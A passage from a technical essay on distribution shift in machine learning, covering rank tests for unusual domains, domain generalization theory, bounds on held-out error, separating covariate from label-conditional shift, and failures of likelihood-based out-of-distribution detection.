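| PACS (image styles) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 5 | 0.20 |
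| CivilComments (online comments) | 16 | 0.063 |
| GlobalWheat (photos of wheat fields) | 47 | 0.021 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 80 | 0.013 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 323 | 0.003 |

When the significance level is below 1/(K + 1), the test never rejects, however unusual the domain is. Lei and Sudijono show that no nonrandomized test that is valid for every fixed set of data has any power at such levels. They drop that requirement and leave out two units at a time, which gives on the order of N² comparisons from N units. In simulations with 30 states and a significance level of 0.02, the false alarm rate stayed below 0.02, although their theorem guarantees only a looser limit. The other way to get a small p-value from a few domains is to assume normality, as above. The result then depends on the shape of the distribution, which can't be checked with three or four domains.

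An exact p-value is exact only on average over possible sets of training domains. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains this for data points. Suppose we fitted the score in advance and reject any domain that scores above all 19 reference domains. The false alarm rate averages 5%, but if the 19 happen to resemble each other, it is higher for every new domain we compare with them. It exceeds 10% for about one reference set in seven. The new domains' p-values also depend on each other because they share a reference set. Bates and colleagues offer corrected p-values that are valid given the particular reference data.

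### Learning from a population of domains

Machine-learning theorists have used the two-level model mostly to study when a model will work on new domains. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, which first appeared in 2000, Baxter (2011) models a learner in an "environment" of related tasks with a probability distribution over them. He proves that if a set of candidate models does well on enough training tasks, it will probably contain good models for new tasks from the same environment. He traces the idea to hierarchical Bayesian statistics.

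Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit Baxter with the two-stage model and let both p(x) and p(y|x) vary between domains. Their motivating task is to pick out one type of cell in a blood sample, with each patient as a domain. The classifier takes as input both the cell's measurements and the distribution of all that patient's measurements. If p(y|x) is a function of p(x) across the population, the best such classifier is optimal in almost every new domain without any labels from it. In general, however, the method's error approaches the best possible only as both the number of domains and the number of points in each grow.

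The number of domains and the number of examples are separate budgets. Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, observe that with very many domains the problem becomes ordinary learning, since we can take one example from each and treat them as independent draws. A few large datasets offer no such shortcut. Wang and colleagues prove that in the worst case a learner needs a minimum number of domains even with unlimited data from each. With E training domains, the average error above the best possible is at least

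c · min{ (m − 1)/(E h), √((m − 1)/E) },

where c is a constant, m is the number of distinct inputs in their hard example, and h measures how consistent the labels are across domains. When h is small, halving this lower bound takes four times as many domains.

They also trained models on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which color predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. The shape of the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every domain. In a test domain where color was uninformative, ordinary training on the pooled data reached 67.0% accuracy with 4 training domains, 72.3% with 10 and 74.4% with 192.

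Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, set an easier goal. They assume that some classifier in the chosen class has an error below a threshold in every domain, and ask how many random domains a learner needs to find one that stays near the threshold in almost all new domains. The answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains that the classifiers can split in every possible way, with error clearly below the threshold on any chosen subset and above it on the rest. This dimension is at most of order d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a class of classifiers is, and α is the margin between "below" and "above". It can be much smaller if the domains are alike. A few domains may therefore be enough to reach a tolerable error, even when reaching the best possible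 error would take many more.

Set-valued predictions, which list several labels when the model is unsure, still need assumptions about the population of domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) aims for sets that include each label often enough in nearly every domain. It shows that, for linear classifiers with two or more features, no number of training domains ensures that performance on them matches performance in the population if the domains can be anything. If the inputs in each class are Gaussian, with a covariance that differs between domains only in scale, a finite number suffices. That number grows with the number of features and the square of the number of labels.

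*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies populations in which p(y|x) varies so much that the best classifier changes from domain to domain. For example, each annotator can be a domain, and annotators may disagree about whether the same sentence is offensive. A classifier that uses only the sentence then makes more errors than one that also uses information about the annotator, such as age, provided that this information would confidently change some predictions. The pooled model can therefore do badly on an annotator whose label score is unremarkable.

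### When nobody draws the domains at random

The main objection to the rank test is that deployment domains are chosen. A developer trains on hospitals that agree to share records and sells to hospitals that want to buy. Researchers who run multi-site trials have the same problem. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) notes that participation is usually voluntary and sites often opt out, which can bias conclusions about the wider population.

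If a new hospital comes from a different population, a low p-value correctly signals a violation of the test's null hypothesis, which is exchangeability. A high p-value still means that this hospital's score is ordinary among the training hospitals, but it is less reassuring, because it is no guarantee that the score of the next customer, who may have been chosen in another way, will be ordinary too.

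The p-value is most misleading when the held-out domain is selected based on its score. If someone holds out the most unusual of 20 hospitals because it is unusual, the p-value is 0.05 by construction. Holding out each hospital in turn and reporting the lowest p-value has the same effect, since one of them always ranks highest. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design* (2021) rules out this kind of test when researchers choose the treated units to satisfy an optimality criterion.

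When selection is milder, we can calculate how much of it would be enough to make the result lose significance. Lei and Sudijono let each of N units have a probability between 1/(ΓN) and Γ/N of being the treated one, where Γ = 1 means a random draw. In their leave-two-out test, California's result might lose significance at the 5% level once Γ passes about 1.4, a modest departure from a random draw. For the plain rank test, the worst-case p-value is Γ times the reported one. A domain that ranks first among 100 therefore keeps a p-value of at most 0.05 as long as no domain was more than five times as likely to be held out as under a random draw.

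The rank is still a useful description without any assumption about selection. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (2020) justifies comparing one unit's prediction error with the others' to gauge how large such errors tend to be, without assuming random assignment. Reporting that a hospital scores higher than 37 of the 39 training hospitals is informative in the same way, but 37 out of 39 is not an error rate.

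Some guarantees assume that the new domain is close to the training domains, rather than that all domains are drawn at random. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, argue that the number of training domains available in practice is too small to reveal enough about the population's average error. They instead bound the error in a new domain by a weighted average of the training errors plus three terms: the distance from the new domain to the nearest mixture of training domains, the largest distance between training domains, and any difference in labeling. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives a similar bound for any mixture. In the kidney example, a hospital with 60% of patients over 70 matches some mixture of the training hospitals if the training hospitals' shares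 range from 3% to 65%, but not if they all lie between 17% and 23%. The pool is only one possible mixture, so the nearest mixture can be much closer to the new hospital. Unlabeled data from the new hospital can't reveal the labeling term, though.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop even the closeness assumption and let an adversary choose every domain. No absolute guarantee is then possible, since the training hospitals could all be identical and the new one completely different. Their learner only has to do about as well in the new domain as the worst classifier that has low error in every training domain. If the training domains are uninformative, some of those classifiers do badly in the new domain and the guarantee is vacuous. With k training domains and VC dimension d, the number of labeled examples needed grows roughly as dk. It falls to roughly d if the comparison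 also includes classifiers that fail in a small share of the training domains, such as 1%. When the domains do come from a population, this broader comparison reduces the number of labeled examples needed but not the number of domains.

A developer who can still choose the training sites can make exchangeability more plausible by sampling them at random. *Using Survey Data* describes stratified random sampling. Researchers divide the eligible sites into groups, draw at random within each group, and replace any site that declines with another from its group. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) acknowledges that many experimenters favor random selection, but studies deliberate choices that limit the worst-case loss. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) also picks sites deliberately, to guard against specific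 shifts that researchers name in advance. Sites chosen this way may well produce a better model for those shifts, but a rank test against them no longer gives an exact p-value.

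## What theory says about telling the two shifts apart

Missing labels, inputs that the training distribution never produces, and unrecorded variables remain obstacles to separating covariate shift from label-conditional shift, however much training data we collect and however well we fit p(x) and p(y|x).

### Without held-out labels

Suppose that labels are 0 or 1 and that a fixed function f(x) gives the label in every training domain. Two held-out domains have the same input distribution q(x), but the labels equal f(x) in the first and 1 − f(x) in the second. A developer who has labeled training data but only unlabeled held-out inputs has the same data in both cases, so any detector raises an alarm with the same probability in both. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate therefore detects a complete reversal of the labels only 5% of the time.

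The argument covers detectors that monitor a model's predictions or confidence, because the model computes both from the inputs. It also limits how accurate predictions can be across the two domains, because any classifier is wrong about each input in exactly one of them. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to labels that are unconstrained only in one region of the input space. If that region holds 20% of the held-out inputs, the errors made there add up to 20 percentage points across the two domains, so they contribute at least 10 points to the error rate in one domain.

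We can avoid this result by making assumptions, but the conclusion then depends on which ones we choose. In the kidney example, about 24% of patients at the hospital with more disease were over 70, compared with 20% at the training hospitals. The unlabeled records fit both assumptions equally well, but this age mix implies that 20% of patients have a diagnosis if p(x|y) is fixed and 11% if p(y|x) is fixed.

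A fairly small number of labels can reveal a large change in p(y|x). The hospital with the new recording rule has the usual age mix, so its unlabeled records look just like the training hospitals' records. But its diagnosis rate is 17% instead of 10%, and about 130 labeled records give an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% level. Since the age mix is the same, only a change in p(y|x) can explain the increase.

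### Inputs that the training distribution never produces

Labels don't help if there is nothing to compare them with. For a binary label, the conditional probability p(y=1|x) is any function g(x) that satisfies

∫_B g(x) p(x) dx = p(y=1 and x in B)

for every set of inputs B. Suppose that Z is a region to which p gives zero probability. We can set g to any constant c between 0 and 1 inside Z, and every one of these integrals stays the same, because Z contributes nothing to any of them. All of the resulting functions are therefore equally valid versions of p(y=1|x). But if q gives Z a positive probability q(Z), the average of g over the held-out inputs includes the term c·q(Z), which depends on our arbitrary choice of c. This is the proof that Chen and Xia give for their claim that the average gap is arbitrary.

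For example, suppose that no training hospital admits children, but 30% of a new hospital's patients are children, and 1% of those children have the diagnosis. Suppose also that the relation for adults is the same everywhere. The average change in the rate of diagnosis is then 0 if we choose c = 0.01 and 0.297 if we choose c = 1. No amount of data from the training hospitals or the new one favors either choice. The covariate shift is well defined, but its KL divergence is infinite because children have positive probability under q and zero probability under p.

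Even if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, the training data may not determine what it is on the held-out inputs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that each range from −1 to 1. The training inputs fill the upper left and lower right quarters of this square, and the held-out inputs fill the other two. The training labels are 1 in the upper left quarter and 0 in the lower right. The rules "1 if x₂ is positive" and "1 if x₁ is negative" both fit the training data perfectly but disagree about every held-out input, and either could be the relation that holds in both domains. Each feature has the same uniform distribution in both domains, so a detector that checks one feature at a time would also miss the covariate shift.

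In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examine which assumptions make learning possible when the held-out inputs are unlabeled. According to Johansson and colleagues' summary, an unchanged p(y|x) and a small discrepancy between the input distributions are not sufficient together. If p(y|x) is unchanged and the supports overlap, the labels are identifiable, but this can require a very large amount of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that the number of samples required can grow without bound as the input space grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, most of those samples can be unlabeled inputs from the held-out domain.

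In practice, the boundary of the support matters less than where training examples become scarce. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so p(y|x) is defined at every x. But if the training inputs come from N(0, 1), we would need about 3.5 million examples to expect one above 5.

### Variables that nobody recorded

A missing variable can change p(y|x), as smoking did in the kidney example, and a simple case shows by how much. Let y = x + 4u, where u is 0 or 1, doesn't depend on x and is missing from the data. Suppose that u is 1 for half of the training examples and 90% of the held-out ones. The mean label at x is then x + 4(0.5) = x + 2 in training and x + 4(0.9) = x + 3.6 in the held-out domain. It has moved by 1.6 at every x, although the rule that produces y from x and u is the same in both domains. In general,

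p(y|x) = Σ_u p(y|x, u) p(u|x),

so a change in how common u is can change the left side even when p(y|x, u) is fixed.

The total divergence between the two domains is 0.37 nats, all of it label-conditional shift. Recording u would turn all of it into covariate shift.

Neither the size of the model's error nor the label score reveals this change. The trained model predicts x + 2 and misses by exactly 2 on every example in both domains. The fitted p(y|x) gives probability 1/2 to each of the two possible labels, so −log p(y|x) is 0.69 nats for every example, and the excess label score is zero whichever baseline we use. The held-out labels are less noisy than the training labels, and this exactly offsets the divergence. The average signed error (y minus the prediction) does reveal the change, because it is 0 in training and 1.6 in the held-out domain, so it is worth reporting beside the label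 score. Adding 1.6 to every prediction would reduce the squared error in the held-out domain from 4 to 1.44.

If the hidden variable affects the inputs too, one change can cause both shifts at once. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, derive how the best linear predictor moves in this situation. A version of their model with one feature is x = e + w and y = x + 2e, where e is hidden and w is noise with variance 1. If s² is the variance of e and everything is normal with mean zero, the best prediction of y is x multiplied by

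1 + 2s²/(s² + 1).

When s² rises from 1 to 4, the variance of x rises from 2 to 5 and the best slope rises from 2 to 2.6. Importance weighting can make the training inputs as spread out as the held-out inputs, but it doesn't correct the slope, because the mean training label at each x is still 2x.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out that p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can then all change together, even though the joint distribution of x and y given the hidden variable is stable. In one of the paper's simulations, an example of Simpson's paradox, y rises with x within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data predicts that y falls as x rises. Adding summary statistics of each domain's inputs recovered the correct direction, and adding a feature that carries information about the hidden variable improved predictions further.

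This matters for the label score because the p(y|x) of the pooled training data is also a mixture. At each x, it averages the training domains' p(y|x), weighted by how common x is in each domain. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, the pooled p(y|x) matches that of no domain, so every training domain would show label-conditional shift against the pool. A high label score would therefore not show that a held-out domain is exceptional.

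Recording more features makes it less likely that a relevant variable is missing, but Johansson and colleagues note that it also makes the supports less likely to overlap. Removing features or compressing them into an embedding z can restore the overlap. But p(y|z) averages p(y|x) over all the inputs that share the same z, with weights that depend on the domain, so it can differ between domains even if p(y|x) does not. In the retirement town, for instance, without age in the data we would see only that the rate of diagnosis had doubled.

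Dropping features sometimes has the opposite effect. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove that the best linear predictor is the same in both domains if it uses only the part of the inputs that the hidden variable doesn't affect. In their motivating example, a model trained on rural European regions predicts the economic output of urban ones. They expect a measure of political institutions to be stable between the two domains and urbanization to shift. A predictor restricted to stable features may be less accurate in the training domains, because it ignores information about the hidden variable in the other features.

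### When more training data make things worse

If the relation has changed, more data from the training domains can increase the error in the held-out domain. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, calculate the effect for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks the coefficients toward zero. In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and have the same distribution in both domains, but the vector of true coefficients changes. Let κ be the length of the held-out vector divided by the length of the training vector, and θ the angle between them. As a multiple of the training vector's squared length, the held-out error above the noise is

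κ² with no training data, and 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ² with unlimited training data.

When κ cos θ is above 1/2, more data reduce the error. When it is below 1/2, a model that always predicts zero does better than one that has learned the training relation perfectly. This happens if all the coefficients shrink to less than half their size, or if the coefficient vector keeps its length but turns by more than 60 degrees. Nguyen and colleagues obtained closely matching curves from transformers they trained to solve 32-feature regression problems from examples in the prompt. When the relation changed a lot, giving the transformer more examples of the old relation made its predictions worse.

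With held-out labels, we could therefore plot held-out error against the amount of training data and look for a rise. A rise would suggest, but not prove, that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a model of the wrong form can produce similar curves.

### Bounds on the held-out error

Most theoretical work on this problem doesn't try to diagnose the shift. It looks for an upper limit on a model's error in the new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues introduced the standard approach in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, and Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) developed it in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write R_p(h) and R_q(h) for the error rates of a classifier h in training and in the held-out domain. For every h in a chosen class H, the bound is

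R_q(h) ≤ R_p(h) + d + λ.

The term d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on held-out inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, R_p + R_q, that any single classifier in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the held-out domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so R_q(h) is at most R_q(h*) plus their disagreement rate there. That rate is at most d higher than their disagreement rate on training inputs. The training disagreement rate is in turn at most R_p(h) + R_p(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

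We can estimate R_p(h) from labeled training data and d from inputs alone, but estimating λ requires labels from the held-out domain. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that λ is why adaptation can fail even when the two input distributions are identical. For example, if the labels are reversed, d is 0 and λ is 1, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful.

λ also does not measure how much the relation has changed, because it includes label noise. The best rule for the kidney data is still to predict "no diagnosis" for everyone. λ is therefore 10% + 20% = 30% for the retirement town, where p(y|x) is unchanged, and 10% + 17% = 27% for the hospital with the new recording rule, where p(y|x) changed.

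Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ with a term that measures the change directly. If f_p(x) and f_q(x) are the probabilities of label 1 in the two domains, their bound is

R_q(h) ≤ R_p(h) + d′ + min{ E_p|f_p(x) − f_q(x)|, E_q|f_p(x) − f_q(x)| },

where d′ is a discrepancy between the input distributions similar to d. The last term is 0 for the retirement town and 0.07 for the hospital with the new rule, as we would want.

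| Term | What it measures | What we need to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| R_p(h) | Error in the training domains | Labeled training data |
| d or d′ | Difference between the input distributions, as far as the classifiers can detect it | Inputs from both domains |
| λ | Lowest total error of one classifier in both domains | Labels from both domains and a search over all classifiers in H, which is usually intractable |
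| Gap between f_p and f_q | Change in the relation | Labels from both domains at the same inputs |

The gap between f_p and f_q has no definite value if the supports don't overlap, as one of Zhao and colleagues' own examples shows. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The held-out inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. Zhao and colleagues calculate a gap of 1/2 because their formula for f_p gives label 1 to every x above −1/2. But a rule that gives label 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 agrees with all the labels in both domains, and using it for both functions makes the gap 0. The gap would be 1 if we instead extended each function to the other domain by assigning the opposite of that domain's labels.

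The example shows the danger of hiding covariate shift. Many adaptation methods train an embedding in which the two domains look alike, to reduce d. Here, adding 1 to the training inputs and subtracting 1 from the held-out inputs makes both uniform between 0 and 1, but the labels in the two domains are now reversed. One classifier was perfect in both domains before the transformation, but afterward every classifier's error rates in the two domains add up to 100%. An input score computed on this kind of embedding would therefore be misleadingly low.

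Zhao and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained such embeddings on three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. Held-out accuracy peaked within about ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept rising. They also prove that if an embedding makes two domains identical but their label frequencies differ, the sum of the error rates on the two domains cannot fall below a certain minimum. This lower limit is weak when the label frequencies differ moderately. With deterministic labels and label frequencies of 10% and 20%, it is only about 0.7%.

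### Comparing labels across matched inputs

Chen and Xia avoid the problem of mismatched supports by matching each training input x with nearby held-out inputs x′ and comparing the labels of the matched pairs, instead of comparing labels at the same input. They call the usual comparison a "point" shift and theirs a "pair" shift in an earlier version of the work, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025).

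The matching comes from optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan γ is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x has distribution p and x′ has distribution q. The input shift is

S_X = min over γ of { E_γ[distance(x, x′)] + β KL(γ || p × q) }.

The first part is the average distance between paired inputs. The second penalizes plans for departing from random pairing, with a strength of β. If β is zero, S_X is the Wasserstein-1 distance, but more than one plan may then be optimal. Any positive β makes the best plan, γ*, unique. The relation shift is

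S_Y|X = E_γ*[ W₁(p(y|x), q(y|x′)) ],

where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two label distributions. Every x in a pair comes from the training distribution and every x′ from the held-out distribution, so the formula never uses p(y|x) at an input where the training distribution leaves it undefined.

The bound on the held-out error is

R_q(h) ≤ R_p(h) + L_h L′ S_X + L S_Y|X.

The weights are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. L_h limits how much the model's prediction can change per unit of distance between inputs. L limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the label, and L′ limits how much it can change per unit of change in the prediction. To prove the bound, Chen and Xia pair each training example with a held-out example according to γ*, and pair their labels to minimize the average distance between them. The losses within a pair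 differ by at most L times the distance between the labels plus L_h L′ times the distance between the inputs. Averaging over all pairs gives the two shift terms.

L and L′ are both 1 for absolute error but can be much larger for cross-entropy. If predicted probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, L is 4.6 and L′ is 100, so even a small input shift can make the bound very loose. L_h is also hard to calculate for a large neural network. Chen and Xia therefore suggest applying the method to the network's internal representation, so that only its last layer counts as h. The scores then measure shift in that representation, which can differ from the shift in the original data.

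Their DataShifts algorithm estimates both terms from labeled samples of each domain. Random samples in many dimensions tend to be far apart even when they come from the same distribution, which inflates a simple estimate of S_X. With a small β, this error shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d) for N examples with d features, so halving it with 20 features takes about a million times as much data. To correct for this, Chen and Xia split each domain's sample in half, measure the transport distance between the halves, and use it to adjust the distance between domains. The corrected estimate stayed accurate in their simulations with 70 features. The supporting theorems assume β = 0 for S_X and β > 0 for S_Y|X, so they don't fully cover the main experiments, which used β = 0.2 for both. This gap probably matters little, because the estimate of S_Y|X rose only from 1.446 to 1.490 when they varied β from 0.001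 to 0.2 on one dataset.

### How well the bound tracks real errors

Chen and Xia tested the bound on three tasks. The first was to predict the thermal stability of enzymes, using public competition data on about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network with 20 input features on 60 families and treated each of the other 120 as a held-out domain. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors, and S_Y|X was large. Chen and Xia conclude that changes in the relation between inputs and labels explain why thousands of competitors struggled to predict stability in new families.

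The bound was very close, but the explanation is less certain. The 60 training families were those with the lowest error in a preliminary fit, so they were not exchangeable with the other 120, and we can't use the result to estimate how unusual a typical new family would be. The 20 features probably miss some properties that affect an enzyme's stability, so part of the shift may come from unrecorded variables rather than a difference in the underlying chemistry.

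On the other two tasks, ColoredMNIST and PACS, Chen and Xia trained networks by three methods, two of which try to reduce input shift, and compared the bound with the held-out error at regular intervals during training. On ColoredMNIST the bound followed the error well, and both were lower for those two methods. On PACS, where the representation has 2,048 dimensions instead of 128, the bound was much looser. It still moved in the same direction as the error within each training run, so it may be useful for comparing versions of a model, but it is a poor estimate of the error's size.

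### The price of matching

Two matched inputs can have different labels simply because they are different inputs. Suppose 99% of training inputs are at x = 0 and 1% are at x = 3, y = 2x without noise, and the model predicts 2x. All the held-out inputs are at x = 3. In one version of the held-out domain, the relation is unchanged, so every label is 6. In the other, it has changed and every label is 0. Since the held-out inputs are all at one point, only one transport plan is possible. It matches 99% of them with training inputs at 0 and 1% with training inputs at 3, so S_X is 2.97 in both versions.

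| Held-out labels at x = 3 | Real change in the relation | S_Y\|X | Bound on absolute error | Actual absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (relation unchanged) | 0 | 5.94 | 11.88 | 0 |
| 0 (relation changed) | 6 | 0.06 | 6 | 6 |

The bound is correct in both versions and exact in the second, but S_Y|X fails as a diagnostic because it is large when the relation between X and Y is stable and close to zero when that relation has changed.

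Suppose the training relation changes the label distribution by at most K per unit of distance, and let D be the average distance between matched inputs. By the triangle inequality, the distortion (the difference between S_Y|X and the average real change at the held-out inputs) is at most K·D. In the example, K·D is 2 × 2.97 = 5.94, and both versions reach this limit. If S_Y|X is larger than K·D, the relation must have changed; otherwise we can't tell. This check needs a K that also holds between and beyond the training inputs, so we have to assume how steep the relation is where we have no training data.

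Label noise also distorts the estimate. DataShifts has only one label per input, so it compares individual labels instead of label distributions, and two labels drawn from the same distribution usually differ. If we matched patients of the same age within the kidney training data, the estimate of S_Y|X would be 0.16, although nothing has changed. For the hospital with the new recording rule, it would be 0.21, while the true value is 0.07. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is never negative and is at most the sum of the typical noise levels in the two domains. We could get a baseline by applying the estimator to two halves of the training data, as they already do for the inputs.

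Their own test of this bias used ten features, a label equal to the input's distance from the origin plus noise, and a true relation shift of 1. The bias was 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.49 when it was 1, and 10.3 when it was 10. The test is less informative about steepness. Both domains have the same input distribution, and held-out labels are 1 higher on average at any given input. Without noise, the positive and negative differences in distance cancel and the average is still 1, as long as matched inputs differ in their distance from the origin by less than 1. If the true shift were zero, these differences would not cancel, and the estimate would be too high.

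Chen and Xia also compared their bound with that of Zhao and colleagues on synthetic classification data, using the true labeling functions to calculate the older bound. Their bound became the tighter one as either kind of shift grew. But the labeling function there was a logistic curve whose value changes by at most 0.25 per unit of distance, so a stable relation could add little to S_Y|X. A steeper function would have been a harder test. The alternative is to compare labels only at inputs that both domains share, as some methods for attributing lost accuracy do, which leaves the change elsewhere unmeasured.

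## Controlled tests of shift detectors

Researchers can test a shift detector on held-out data that they chose or constructed themselves, so that they know what has changed. The best-known result of this kind is a failure of the input score on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and then scored SVHN, a set of photos of house numbers. The average of −log p(x) was 3.46 bits per dimension on fresh CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the excess input score of the house numbers is about −2,300 nats, and a rule that flags high scores would rate them as more normal than CIFAR-10 itself.

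Glow also gave higher likelihoods to MNIST (handwritten digits) after training on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reports both failures. Averaging five Glow models made no difference. But a Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood, so the effect runs in only one direction.

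### Four explanations

Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but their variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the color channel. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated log p(x) by a quadratic around the shared mean. For a simplified Glow that changes volume by the same factor everywhere, the approximation gives the lower-variance set a higher likelihood, whatever the model's parameters. Fading the images toward gray raised the likelihood of both sets, and a constant image scored just 0.59 bits per dimension. The entropy term of the raw score explains these results. Kim and Yoon tested this explanation by raising the entropy of the out-of-distribution images, which moved the likelihoods into the expected order across ten pairs of datasets.

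Another explanation is typicality. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 features, the density is highest at the center, but nearly every sample lies about √3072, or 55, away from it. A point at the center scores 1,536 nats below the average sample, but the distribution would essentially never produce it. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore flag a batch of images if its average score is too far from the training average in either direction. This amounts to using the absolute value of the excess input score. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from validation images and measure how far their average scores are from the training average.

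With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and every ten-image batch, with about 1% false alarms. But it flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, even with 150 images per batch. When Glow was trained on celebrity photos, its scores for CIFAR images had almost the same distribution as its scores for new celebrity photos, so no test based on the score alone could work.

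Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would remain even if we knew p(x) exactly, because density depends on the coordinates. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the new density is

p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|,

so it falls wherever f spreads points apart. Some f makes the density of almost any distribution uniform. For example, suppose the training inputs follow N(0, 1) and we record each one as its percentile. Every input then has the same density, and a held-out domain at N(3, 1), whose excess was 4.5 nats in the original coordinates, has an excess of zero. The typicality test fails too, since every score equals the average. We have lost no information, only the ranking.

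The remaining explanation is imperfect fit. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that nobody expects to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. The true density there should be zero, and a model that puts a high density there is wrong. They object to the typicality account because it requires the two distributions to overlap. If they did overlap, no test could separate single images perfectly, and a wrong density model could beat the right one. (A model with density proportional to p(x)/q(x) would give the best possible ranking.)

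I don't think these accounts exclude each other, but the last two start from different assumptions. Le Lan and Dinh assume that p(x) is positive everywhere. If p(x) is exactly zero for images of house numbers, it is zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model would flag them all.

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so experiments on images can't show which assumption is right, even when a model ranks the outliers correctly. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models give these outliers a lower likelihood, but in its experiments the same models' densities are inaccurate away from the training data.

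### Likelihood in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still consider the raw likelihood of an image unreliable. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, repeats the warning that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection. However, −log p(x) did well on most of the tabular datasets described earlier. For images, researchers now tend to keep the generative model and change either the statistic or the space in which they measure density.

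In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use a flow that maps each image to a list of numbers. If the image comes from the training distribution, the numbers should look like independent draws from a normal distribution. The method tests whether they do, instead of computing their density. A normal density depends only on the sum of squares, so a list made up entirely of 1s and −1s has about the same density as a typical random sample, though no random sample would look like it. The method works on single images and controls the false alarm rate.

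In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) estimate density with a diffusion model fitted to the features from a trained classifier's second-to-last layer. They also prove that low density is the best possible detection rule if out-of-distribution inputs are spread uniformly. Whether inputs are spread uniformly depends on the coordinates, so choosing a feature space amounts to choosing which held-out domains to look for.

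### Distances in a network's features

Two simpler scores use the same features without fitting a flexible density model. For the Mahalanobis distance, we compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each training class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The score of an input with features z is

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean is the negative log density under that class's normal distribution, up to a constant. A variant called the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all the classes together, so the score becomes a log ratio of two densities.

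The nearest-neighbor score is the distance r from z to its k-th nearest training example. If the k neighbors fill a ball of radius r in m dimensions, the density near z is roughly proportional to 1/r^m, so −log p(z) is about m log r plus a constant. Both scores are therefore input scores in feature space, as Järve and colleagues observe.

Their comparison gives the AUROC for separating the training distribution from similar and from dissimilar image sets:

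| Score on the same features | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | ImageNet-200, similar | ImageNet-200, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
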